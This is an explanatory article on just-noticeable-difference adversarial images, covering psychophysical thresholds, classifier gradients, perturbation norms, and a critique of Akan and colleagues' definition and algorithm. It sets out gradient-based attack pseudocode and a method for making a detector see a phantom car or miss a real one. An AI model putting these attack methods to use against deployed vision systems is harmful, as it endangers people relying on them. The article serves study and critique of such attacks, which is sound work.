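# Just-noticeable-difference adversarial examples: the first image change that makes a classifier change its label

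## Background: noticing a difference, and changing a classifier's label

A just-noticeable-difference adversarial image is the first in a series of increasingly distorted copies of a picture to get a wrong label from an image classifier. The first part of the name comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to the sensations they produce, where the just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change a person can detect. The second part comes from machine learning, where adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake.

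### The just noticeable difference in people

To measure a JND, an experimenter needs a reference stimulus (a weight, a tone, a photograph) and a second stimulus that differs from it by a controlled amount. Asking people whether they notice a difference works badly, because some say yes readily and others only when they are certain. Most experimenters therefore use a two-alternative forced-choice test (two-choice test). On every trial, the observer compares the two stimuli and must pick one, such as the heavier weight or the more distorted picture. An observer who cannot tell must still answer, and will be right half the time by luck.

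Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, ran such a test on photographs. Observers saw an original and a distorted copy in random order, for one second each, separated by a half-second blank. They then chose the one that looked more distorted. The researchers tested each distortion at a range of strengths, over 120 trials.

Plotted against the size of the change, the share of correct answers forms a curve, the psychometric function. It starts near 50%, where observers are guessing, and usually climbs in an S shape towards 100%. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, use a standard formula for it. For a two-choice test with the threshold set at 75% correct, their formula reduces to

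p(x) = 1 − ½ · 2^(−(x/t)^β)

where p(x) is the probability of a correct answer, x the size of the change, t the threshold and β the steepness of the curve. With β = 1, an observer is right 75% of the time at the threshold, about 65% of the time at half the threshold, and 87.5% of the time at twice the threshold. Nothing on the curve marks a point where noticing begins.

Experimenters choose the threshold level, usually 75% correct in a two-choice test. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) explains that, for picture quality, 75% correct corresponds to really detecting the difference half the time. An observer who sees the difference on half the trials gets those right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, which adds 25% to the first 50%. According to *A review of human sensory dynamics*, measured thresholds generally correspond to detection rates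 between 65% and 80%, depending on the method, so a JND is hard to interpret without its detection rate.

These measurements take many trials. Witton and colleagues estimate that an accurate curve may need more than 100 trials at each of at least five sizes of change. Even trained adults lose concentration on a few per cent of trials. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) used 1,500 choices from five observers to measure a single threshold on distorted images.

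The JND also depends on the reference. The German physiologist Ernst Weber reported in 1834 that people compare weights by proportion. In the figures of a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *7.2 Psychophysics*, a typical person can just tell 15 grams from 15.5 grams, but at 90 grams needs a full 3 grams more. Both increments are one thirtieth of the starting weight. Weber's former student Gustav Fechner later named the regularity Weber's law and wrote it as

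ΔS = kS

with S the magnitude of the reference, ΔS the JND and k a constant, the Weber fraction, here 1/30. The law holds roughly for vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, as Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, recounts, but it breaks down at low intensities, and most of all in dim light, where people need a larger proportional change.

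Weber's law concerns only detection, as the psychologist Daniel Algom insists in a critique of how his colleagues use it (Algom, in *The Weber–Fechner Law*). S and ΔS are both physical quantities, he argues, and the observer only indicates when two stimuli are distinguishable. The law does not describe what the difference feels like or what the observer takes the stimulus to be.

### Image classifiers and their gradients

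An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three. In the common eight-bit format, a grey pixel's number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore has 150,528 numbers. From these, the classifier, usually a neural network, computes one raw score for each possible class. A final softmax step converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where x is the image and F(x)ᵢ is the score for class i.

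A classifier's label contains very little of the information in its scores. The classifier gives the label "dog" both to an image that scores 0.98 for "dog" and to one that scores 0.40 for "dog" and 0.39 for "wolf".

It helps to think of each possible image as a point in a space with one axis for every number in the list. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the classifier switches from one label to another, because the two highest scores are equal there. An invented classifier with three grey pixels and two classes, "cat" and "dog", is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the raw score for "cat" exceeds the raw score for "dog" by

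m = (4x₃ − 3x₁ − 480) / 20

where x₁ and x₃ are the first and third pixels, and the middle pixel has no influence. For the image (100, 150, 200), m is 1, and softmax gives 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "dog". The decision boundary is the plane on which m is zero. Brighten the first pixel by 3 and darken the third by 4, and m falls to −0.25. The score for "cat" drops to 0.44, and the label is now "dog".

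In this case one can see from the formula which pixels to change. Nobody can do that for a network with 150,528 inputs, so an attacker uses the gradient of a loss, a single number for how badly the scores fit a given label. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the score for that label, so it is near zero when the score is near 1 and grows as the score shrinks. During training, engineers adjust the network's internal weights to reduce the loss. To attack a finished network, one leaves the weights alone and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient has one entry for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For the three-pixel image and the label "cat", the gradient is (0.040, 0, −0.054), so the loss rises if the first pixel gets brighter or the third gets darker, and the middle pixel has no effect.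 The change (3, 0, −4) that turned "cat" into "dog" points in the same direction as this gradient.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction as the attacker wants (NIST (2025)). Producing one against a trained model is called an evasion attack. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change no one can see.

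An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access. The main reason to study it anyway, given by NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. Images suit white-box attacks well because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can follow the gradient directly.

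Attacks also differ in which wrong labels they accept. A targeted attack seeks one wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "parrot" for an image of a dog. An untargeted attack (sometimes called "non-targeted") accepts any wrong label. An untargeted attack can change the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack changes them by gradient descent to lower the loss for the chosen label. Targeted attacks are harder when there are more than two classes, because the nearest part of the decision boundary may lead to a different wrong label.

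### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the changed image and the original. A norm reduces it to one number, which lets us measure how similar the two images are. The table below gives the four commonly used norms of the perturbation (3, 0, −4) from the cat-and-dog example. The last column divides the pixel values by 255 first, as many papers do.

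| Norm | How to compute it | In grey levels | On a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the changed values | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | add up the absolute changes: 3 + 0 + 4 | 7 | 0.027 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: √(9 + 0 + 16) | 5 | 0.020 |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute change | 4 | 0.016 |

L1 and L2 are given by the formula (Σ|vᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 or 2. L-infinity is the limit of this formula as p grows, and L0 is a count of the changed values, called a norm only by convention. The choice matters because the norms can rank two perturbations in opposite orders. In the 224-by-224 colour photograph, a haze that shifts every one of the 150,528 values by a single level has size 1 under L-infinity and about 388 under L2. A speck that shifts one value by 255 has size 255 under both, so the haze is smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2. None of the four measures depends on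 the underlying image, so a given perturbation has the same size on a clear sky as on a gravel path, where an observer would have more trouble finding it. Carlini and Wagner, who use L0, L2 and L-infinity, concede that no distance metric is a perfect measure of what people find similar.

Engineers who compress or transmit images have measures of their own, and papers on adversarial images often borrow two of them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, and expresses it in decibels. For eight-bit images,

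PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a closer copy, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. The perturbation (3, 0, −4) has a mean squared error of 25/3, or 8.33, which gives a PSNR of 38.9 decibels. A shift of one grey level in every pixel gives 48.1 decibels. The mean squared error is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, so for an image of known size, PSNR gives the same information as the L2 norm on a different scale.

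The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to get closer to what people see. It compares the two images through small windows, and in each window, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) sets out, it multiplies three terms: one for average brightness, one for contrast, and one for structure, meaning how far the pixels of the two windows rise and fall together. In its common form the product is

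SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the fraction stable. The average over all windows is the SSIM of the pair. It cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the images are identical.

SSIM can distinguish changes that PSNR scores the same. In a window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, and so does adding random noise of 10 levels up or down, unrelated to the picture. With the customary constants, SSIM is about 0.995 for the brightened window and about 0.72 for the noisy one, which is much closer to how the two would look to a viewer. SSIM is still only a formula, though, and *Understanding SSIM* (2020) documents unexpected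 and even invalid results on real pairs of images and warns against drawing conclusions about quality from SSIM alone.

### Where the two ideas met

Akan, Genc and Yarman Vural (2020), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Machines to Generate Adversarial Images*, applied the JND from experimental psychology to classifiers. They proposed that a machine's JND is the smallest change to an image that fools the model, and they searched for it by gradually distorting the image until the model mislabeled it. A longer paper, *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021), gave a fuller definition and many more experiments. It appeared in the journal *Signal, Image and Video Processing* the next year (Akan, Akbaş and Yarman Vural, 2022).

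Both papers describe the wrong label as the moment the machine notices that the image has changed. But an observer in a two-choice test compares two stimuli, while a classifier labels a single image. The 2020 paper says that the JND of a machine is "quite different than human perception", but does not pursue the point. The method therefore leaves open whether a changed label is the same as a noticed difference, and the answer depends first on what the definition requires.

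## The definition: the first image that gets a wrong label

The definition needs a classifier, an image that it labels correctly, and a way to distort the image a little at a time. Akan and colleagues stated it in 2020, and Akan and colleagues repeated it almost word for word in the longer paper of 2021. Let M be the classifier, x the image and y its true label. The series starts from the undistorted image, x(0) = x, and each later image is the previous one plus some noise:

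x(k+1) = x(k) + n(k)

Here k counts the steps, and n(k) holds one small change for every pixel value. In both papers the noise comes from the gradient of a cost function. The first flip is the step K that satisfies two conditions:

M[x(k)] = y for every k below K

M[x(k)] ≠ y for every k from K on

The image x(K) is the JND adversarial image.

The three-pixel classifier from the background section shows the definition at work. Start from the image (100, 150, 200), which it labels "cat", and let every step add (0.75, 0, −1). (Real image files need whole grey levels, but the invented classifier accepts fractions.)

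| k | Image x(k) | m | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 150, 200) | 1.00 | 0.73 | cat |
| 1 | (100.75, 150, 199) | 0.69 | 0.67 | cat |
| 2 | (101.5, 150, 198) | 0.38 | 0.59 | cat |
| 3 | (102.25, 150, 197) | 0.06 | 0.52 | cat |
| 4 | (103, 150, 196) | −0.25 | 0.44 | dog |

The label changes at the fourth step, so K is 4 and the JND adversarial image is (103, 150, 196). The score for "cat" had been falling since the first step, but the definition depends only on the label.

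### Two formulas for the difference

The JND itself is the difference between x(0) and x(K), and the two papers write it differently. The formula of the 2020 paper is

JND(M) = ‖x(0) − x(K)‖ / x(0)

The numerator is a norm, which is a single number, but the denominator is a whole image, so the division, taken literally, returns another image. In the example it gives 5/100, 5/150 and 5/200, and it is undefined wherever a pixel is black, because the value there is zero. Presumably the formula should divide by the norm of the original image. That gives 5/269, or about 1.9%, a ratio of the same form as the Weber fraction.

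A ratio is a sensible measure for people, whose JND grows with the reference. A classifier's JND does not necessarily grow this way, and the 2020 paper does not test whether it does. If the middle pixel of the example is brightened from 150 to 250, the same four steps lead to the same flip, because the invented classifier ignores that pixel. But the norm of the original rises to 335, so the ratio drops to 1.5% even though the classifier is exactly as sensitive as before.

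Akan and colleagues dropped the division in the later paper:

JND[M(x)] = |x(0) − x(K)|

They call the bars an "element wise similarity metric", though larger values mean less similarity, and they call the result a difference image, which is (3, 0, 4) in the example. A difference image shows where the pixels changed but not in which direction (the third pixel got darker), and it cannot be used to rank two models or two photographs. The new notation is better than the old in one respect, because JND(M) looks like a property of the model alone, whereas JND[M(x)] correctly shows that the result also depends on the image.

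The JND could be summarized as a single number by taking a norm of x(K) − x(0) and reporting it with the choice of norm and the pixel scale. The later paper comes close to this. It notes that the cost function's squared distance from the original becomes the L2 norm of the JND at step K (strictly, its square), and it reports average L1, L2 and L-infinity distances from its experiments. Describing a model rather than one image would require the mean or median over many images.

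### K is a count of steps

Both papers plot the confidence of Inception v3 against the number of steps, K, for two ImageNet photographs each. In the 2020 paper, the first flip came at K = 509 for a bear and K = 561 for a rooster. In the later paper, it came at K = 63 for a dog and K = 70 for a parrot. The later curves show the score for the target class, which is the wrong label the series is moving toward. The first flip is at the bend in the curve, which the paper calls the elbow. The score climbs steeply soon after the flip and is near 99% by the end of the series.

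With a thousand classes, the label can flip near the start of the climb because a wrong label can win with a score well below 0.5 if the remaining score is spread thinly over the other classes. With only two classes, it would need a score above 0.5. The curve looks a little like a psychometric function, which plots the share of correct answers over many trials against the size of a stimulus. But here the vertical axis shows one model's score on one image, and the horizontal axis does not measure stimulus size.

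The figures 509 and 63 come from different photographs, and the two series used different cost functions. The learning rates, which scale each step, can't be compared either, because the later paper used 0.0001 for ImageNet and the 2020 paper doesn't give one. The fall from 509 to 63 therefore doesn't show that the later method found much smaller changes, or that Inception v3 is eight times as sensitive to dogs as to bears.

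With the invented classifier, one step of (3, 0, −4) reaches the same JND image as before, with K = 1 instead of 4. A step of (6, 0, −8) also gives K = 1, but the perturbation is twice as large. Steps of (0.09, 0, −0.12) give K = 27 and the smallest perturbation so far, with an L2 norm of 4.05 instead of 5. The decision boundary is at a distance of 4 in this direction, and these shorter steps overshoot it by less.

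In general, the perturbation at the first flip is the sum of all the steps before it, so

‖x(K) − x(0)‖ ≤ ‖n(0)‖ + ‖n(1)‖ + … + ‖n(K−1)‖

The two sides are equal only when every step points the same way. If every step has the same length s, the right-hand side is K · s, so the perturbation is at most that long. The K · s bound does not apply to the JND method, because the gradient changes from step to step and the step length changes with it.

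Akan and colleagues measured how many steps different attacks took to fool a classifier with 25% confidence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The fast gradient sign method, which follows only the signs of the gradient at each step, needed 126 steps on average and ended at an L2 distance of 0.393 from the original image. The fast gradient value method, which uses the gradient's actual values, needed 269 steps but ended closer to the original, at 0.236.

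Counts are more informative when the experimenter holds the step size fixed. Most such work uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that moves every pixel value by a set amount at each step and pulls back any change that exceeds a limit. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the smallest number of PGD steps to a wrong label, multiplied by the step size, to estimate an image's distance from the decision boundary. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the same count, called "steps-to-failure", for small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The count separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones better than the course of the loss did. But PGD cuts off every change at its limit, so an image that fails at step 15 need not have a larger perturbation than one that fails at step 5. Papers also number the steps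 differently. A label change after the first update is step 0 for Durgule and K = 1 for Akan and colleagues.

### Assumptions behind the definition

The model must label the original image correctly. Without this condition, a misclassified image would have K = 0 and a JND of zero, as if the model were infinitely sensitive to it. The condition is common in this field. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, consider an adversarial example meaningful only if the model labels the unperturbed image correctly, and Durgule analysed only such images, 3,000 per model. However, the condition leaves misclassified images without a JND. The network in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Akan and colleagues has an accuracy of 88%, so roughly one image in eight has no JND there.

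The definition also requires that some image in the series gets a wrong label. Doldo and colleagues found that an undefended ImageNet network usually changes its label within a few PGD steps, with a median of three at a step size of 1/255, but that some images take thousands of steps and others never flip. When PGD cannot find a wrong label within its distance limit, it often ends up alternating between the same two images. Because each step depends only on the current image, a series that returns to an earlier image will repeat forever. The JND method has no hard limit on distance from the original, but its cost function penalises that distance, so a series could in principle settle where the penalty balances the push towards a wrong label. Akan and colleagues report that all the images they generated fooled the classifier, so this may be rare in practice.

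The most doubtful assumption is that the label stays wrong for every k from K on. Akan and colleagues include this in the definition, and their four plotted examples satisfy it, but nothing guarantees it. Suppose the labels in a series are right, right, wrong, right, and then wrong from there on. The first wrong label comes at k = 2, but no value of K satisfies both conditions, so this image has no JND under the definition as written. The published algorithm of *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* has the same problem. It adds one to its count at every step where the label is still right and does not stop at the first wrong one, so it would return 3 for this series.

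A label can change back to the correct one during an attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks that passed through a wrongly labelled image but finished on a correctly labelled one, which they call "silent success". They tested 100 images per model and found silent successes for 23% of the images on a network with a deliberately jagged loss surface, and for 33% on one that randomly transforms each image before classifying it. These figures probably understate how often labels change back, since they exclude cases where the label returns to the right class and then goes wrong again. The researchers found no silent successes on a standard network or on one trained to resist attacks. This is somewhat reassuring about the results in the JND papers, which attack ordinary networks.

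The reversal can occur even along a straight line. Some networks that train on adversarial images made in a single step suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they learn to withstand the full-sized perturbation but become vulnerable to smaller ones, often within one pass through the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares 20%, 60% and 100% of the same perturbation and finds that, after the overfitting, the smaller perturbations fooled the network more often than the full one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same effect as a distortion of the decision boundary. If a series of images crossed such a region in small steps, the label would become wrong and then correct again, but a series with longer steps might miss the change.

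Attacks that can see only a model's labels must allow for a direction that crosses the boundary more than once. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, move outward from the original image in equal steps along a fixed direction until the label is wrong, then use binary search between the last two images to locate the boundary. Binary search alone would be quicker, but it is safe only when the interval searched contains a single crossing. According to a footnote in *Sign-OPT* (2019), binary search works only in a small local region, and in general a fine-grained search has to come first.

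The repair is easy. Drop the second condition and let K be the smallest k for which M[x(k)] ≠ y. This is what Akan and colleagues' procedure does anyway, since it distorts the image until the label is wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, define the distance along a straight line in the same spirit:

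f(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : x + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label }

where θ is the direction and inf, the infimum, is the greatest lower bound of the distances at which the label is wrong. If the label never changes, f(θ) is infinite. The formula requires nothing of the images beyond the first crossing, and it has no steps that could skip a narrow region. What one gives up with the second condition is the idea of K as a threshold, with changes the model misses on one side and changes it catches on the other.

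Akan and colleagues call x(K) the "least detectable difference" from the original because every earlier image in the series still has the right label. That argument covers only the images in that one series. Another series, with different noise, may reach a wrong label closer to the original, and it may also give a very different K. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object to step counts for this reason. When they attacked one image with ordinary PGD, the attack stalled at about the 14th step and used up its maximum of 50 without finding a wrong label, so by that count the image was among the safest in the set. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the same network on the 15th step.

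## The algorithm: how the image is changed step by step

The result depends on the choice of noise, because a different series of noise can change the label sooner. Akan and colleagues choose the noise by gradient descent on the image. At each step, they move every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers a loss function.

The JND method takes its procedure from style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. The method in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015) starts from an image of white noise and changes its pixels by gradient descent. Its loss is a weighted sum of two errors, one for the content of the photograph and one for the style of the painting. The JND method starts from a correctly labelled photograph instead, and its loss is meant to lead to a wrong label.

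*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced two parts of that loss function while studying what a network retains about an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi recorded the numbers a network computes at one of its layers, then searched, again from random noise, for an image that gives the same numbers. Many images do, but most of them don't look natural, so the search also penalized extreme pixel values and roughness, as a crude substitute for a description of natural images.

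### The cost and the update

The cost in the later JND paper has four terms, each with its own weight:

Cost(x(k)) = λ₁ · Loss(ŷ, y) + λ₂ · ‖x(k) − x(0)‖² + λ₃ · BR(x(k)) + λ₄ · TV(x(k))

Loss is the model's usual loss, such as cross-entropy for a classifier, computed from the output ŷ and a label y. The second term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. BR, for bounded range, penalises pixel values outside the range an image file can hold, and TV, for total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The 2020 paper used the same four terms but weighted only the distance.

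The noise at step k is

n(k) = −α · ∂Cost/∂x(k)

where α is the learning rate. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each term gives every pixel its own push, and one can examine the terms separately.

### Which label goes into the loss

As printed, the loss term works against the attack. Both papers call y the "true output of the model", and the update lowers the cost. Lowering the loss for the true label makes the classifier more confident of that label.

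For the three-pixel classifier, a downhill step on the loss for "cat" darkens the first pixel and brightens the third. A step of length 5 in that direction changes the image from (100, 150, 200) to (97, 150, 204) and raises the score for "cat" from 0.73 to 0.90, so repeating such steps would never change the label to "dog".

Either of two changes would repair the formula. One is to put a minus sign in front of the loss, so that the series increases the loss for the true label, as untargeted attacks usually do. The other is to let y in the loss stand for a wrong label that the attacker picks, which makes the attack targeted.

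The second reading fits the later paper better. Its plots of the dog and the parrot show the score for "the target class", and Akan and colleagues write that the method can also make untargeted attacks "when given an incorrect label". In the same paper, they write the fast gradient sign and fast gradient value methods with a plus sign and the true label, which is correct for an untargeted attack. The minus sign in their own update is correct if the label is wrong. In the 2020 paper, however, the researchers write that for classification they "tried to correctly classify the image" while distorting it, which is hard to reconcile with either repair. The code would resolve this, but Akan's personal website links to code for several other papers and only to a preprint and a citation for these two.

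When the only classes are cat and dog, the repairs move the pixels in the same direction and differ only in the length of their steps. The first step is 2.7 times as long when descending the loss for "dog" as when climbing the loss for "cat". With a thousand classes, the directions also differ, because raising the score for "parrot" is not the same as lowering the score for "dog". K then depends on which wrong label the attacker picks, and neither paper explains how the researchers picked theirs.

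With t for the chosen wrong label and y for the true one, the whole procedure is short:

```
x ← x0
k ← 0
while M(x) = y:
    cost ← λ1·Loss(F(x), t) + λ2·‖x − x0‖² + λ3·BR(x) + λ4·TV(x)
    x ← x − α · (gradient of cost with respect to x)
    x ← clamp(x, 0, 255)
    k ← k + 1
return x, k
```

The loop ends at any wrong label, even one other than t. If t is "parrot", for example, the classifier may first label the changed image of a dog "wolf", and the changed image still meets the definition. A practical version would also need a maximum number of steps, in case the label never changes.

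### The distance term

The gradient of the squared distance is 2(x(k) − x(0)). At the first step this is zero, because the image has not changed yet. At each later step, the distance term moves every pixel back towards its original value, removing a fraction 2αλ₂ of the perturbation built up so far. With the published settings, this fraction is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet.

Akan and colleagues report in the 2020 paper that without this term the image "diverges" from the original. In the later paper they add that it also diverges with distances other than L2. They don't explain why, but it may be due to the gradients. An L1 distance pulls a pixel back with the same strength however far it has moved, so a stronger push from the loss can keep moving it away. An L-infinity distance pulls only on the pixel with the largest change.

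This growing pull could also make a series settle before the label changes. If the loss has a constant gradient g and the other two terms are ignored, the perturbation approaches −λ₁g/(2λ₂). If the decision boundary lies beyond that point, the label never changes.

This happens to the cat if the three-pixel classifier is attacked with the CIFAR-10 weights, λ₁ = 10 for loss and λ₂ = 1 for distance, with "dog" as the chosen label and pixels in grey levels. The series stops about 0.86 from the original image, but the boundary is at a distance of 4. To reach "dog", λ₁ would have to be more than 64 times λ₂. An attacker who fixes the weights in advance cannot know whether they will be enough for a given image, which is one reason other attacks adjust the weight as they go or replace it with a hard limit.

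The balance also depends on the scale of the pixels. Dividing all pixel values by 255 makes the gradient of the loss 255 times as large and the gradient of the distance term 255 times as small. With the same two weights, the ratio of the loss gradient to the distance gradient is then 65,025 times as large. The bounded-range formula uses grey levels from 0 to 255, but neither paper states the scale used in the experiments, so anyone repeating them has to guess it.

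### Bounded range

For a single pixel value p, the bounded-range penalty is

BR(p) = −p if p ≤ 0; p − 255 if p ≥ 255; 0 otherwise

The penalty is 5 for a pixel value of 260 and 3 for a value of −3. Between 0 and 255 the penalty is flat, so its gradient is zero and it does not affect the pixel. Outside that range, it pushes the value back at a constant rate.

But the rate is tiny because the later paper divides the penalty by the number of pixels. With the CIFAR-10 settings, an out-of-range value would move back by less than one ten-thousandth of a grey level per step. Akan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee a valid image, so they also clamp the values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. If they clamp after every step, as in the pseudocode, no value is out of range when they compute the next gradient, and the bounded-range term has practically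 no effect.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's version combines a hard limit on pixel intensity with a soft penalty that grows steeply with the intensity of every pixel, even inside the permitted range. They found that without the soft penalty, pixels tended to cluster at the limit. The JND version has no soft penalty, so it does not penalize pixels for being pure black or pure white.

### Total variation

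Total variation compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right and its neighbour below, squares the differences, and averages them over the image. For an image of height H and width W with C colour channels,

TV = 1/(HWC) · Σ [(right neighbour − pixel)² + (neighbour below − pixel)²]

A grey patch of two by two pixels is enough for an example. Three of the pixels have the value 100, and the bottom right one has the value 140.

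| | Before | Gradient of TV | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Top right | 100 | −20 | 110 |
| Bottom left | 100 | −20 | 110 |
| Bottom right | 140 | 40 | 120 |

The patch contains two differences of 40 and two of zero, so TV is (1,600 + 1,600)/4, or 800. The step in the last column subtracts half the gradient, because αλ₄ is 0.5 in the CIFAR-10 settings. All four differences are now 10, and TV has fallen to 100. The average brightness is still 110, but the bright pixel is darker and its neighbours are brighter.

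That bright pixel might have been a whisker or a glint in the original photograph. The penalty applies to the whole image x(k), not just the perturbation, so it smooths original detail as well as added noise. At the first step there is no added noise to remove, so it only blurs the photograph. This does no harm in style transfer or image inversion, because those methods start from noise. For an attack that starts from a photograph, it would make more sense to apply total variation to the difference x(k) − x(0), which is perfectly smooth at the start and becomes rough only if the attack makes it so.

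Squaring the differences makes the blur worse. A sudden jump of 40 levels adds 1,600 to the penalty, while four steps of 10 add only 400, so spreading an edge over several pixels lowers the penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the squared form is a "quadratic norm", and that total variation in the strict sense does not square the differences. When they tried both, the unsquared form left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, while the squared form removed the spikes but made the images blurrier.

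The JND method blurs a full image far less than it blurs the four-value patch. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to average over, so the same bright pixel would lose 0.026 grey levels in a step instead of 20. As the pixel changes, the distance term pulls it back, and the blurring and the distance term balance when the pixel has lost about a quarter of a grey level. On ImageNet, where the images are larger and the weights are different, they balance at a loss of about 0.00005 grey levels, which is effectively zero.

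According to the printed formulas, neither the total variation term nor the bounded range term should have a noticeable effect, but Akan and colleagues report that ImageNet images made without the two terms were visibly noisier than those made with them. Their code may have scaled the terms differently from the paper, or the version without regularisation may also have lacked the distance term.

### The weights and how the researchers chose them

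The later paper gives these settings:

| Experiment | λ₁ (loss) | λ₂ (distance) | λ₃ (bounded range) | λ₄ (total variation) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Object detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | not stated |

Only the products of the learning rate α and the weights enter the update, so one of the five numbers in each row is redundant. Dividing the four ImageNet weights by 10 and multiplying α by 10 would give exactly the same images. The ImageNet weights would then be 10, 1, 1 and 0.1, with α at 0.001. These match the CIFAR-10 weights except that the total variation weight is a hundredth as large, and α is a fiftieth of its CIFAR-10 value.

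The weights also don't show how much each term matters. The distance term is a sum over all pixel values, while bounded range and total variation are averages, so a weight of 10 on total variation can have much less effect than a weight of 1 on distance. Mahendran and Vedaldi had the same problem and scaled their terms so that each would be near 1 for a reasonable image. They could then keep most settings fixed across very different networks. They write that without this scaling, they had to tune the settings carefully each time.

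Akan and colleagues tuned theirs by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list of candidate values. They kept the combination with the highest value of

PSNR · SSIM / number of iterations

on a set of images held out for the purpose. The numerator rewards closeness to the original, and the denominator rewards speed.

The number of steps affects the score much more than the size of the perturbation does, because PSNR is logarithmic. If SSIM stays the same, a series that takes twice as many steps needs twice the PSNR to keep the same score. Going from 40 to 80 decibels means shrinking the L2 norm of the perturbation by a factor of 100.

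The three-pixel classifier roughly illustrates the consequences, leaving out SSIM, which needs more than three pixels. The single step (3, 0, −4) scores 38.9, the same as its PSNR. The series of 27 short steps ends a fifth closer to the original, with a PSNR of 40.8, but scores only 1.5. Even the single step (6, 0, −8), which moves more than twice the distance to the boundary, scores 32.9. This rule is an odd choice for a method that aims at the smallest noticeable change. The selected ImageNet settings still needed dozens of steps for the two plotted photographs, so either the list of candidates had no very large learning rates or large steps failed for some other reason.

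The researchers used the same rule to set the step sizes for two of the attacks they compared with theirs. The step size for the fast gradient sign method was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet, and for the fast gradient value method it was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet. They ran a third attack, DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, with its published default settings.

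### From a classifier to a detector

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence, instead of a single label. To attack one, Akan and colleagues replaced the loss term and left the rest of the cost function unchanged. In the 2020 paper they tried two losses, one that compared both the coordinates and the class of a box with the desired output, and one that compared only the class. Their detector was RetinaNet, trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

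They changed the pixels in a photograph of an empty road until RetinaNet detected a car in the middle of the road. In the later paper they also did the reverse, changing a photograph of a car until RetinaNet no longer detected the car. They add that the fast gradient sign and fast gradient value methods cannot produce the phantom car because these methods are untargeted. That is true of the formulas in the paper, but both methods become targeted if "car" replaces the true label and a minus replaces the plus.

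The definition of the first flip is harder to apply to detectors, because it assumes one label per image. The natural substitute is the first image in which the phantom car appears, or the first in which the real car is missed. But detectors normally report a box only when its confidence exceeds a cutoff, so K would depend on the cutoff as well as on the network. Lowering the cutoff would make the phantom car appear after fewer steps and the real car disappear after more.

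## What the experiments measured, and how far the numbers can be trusted

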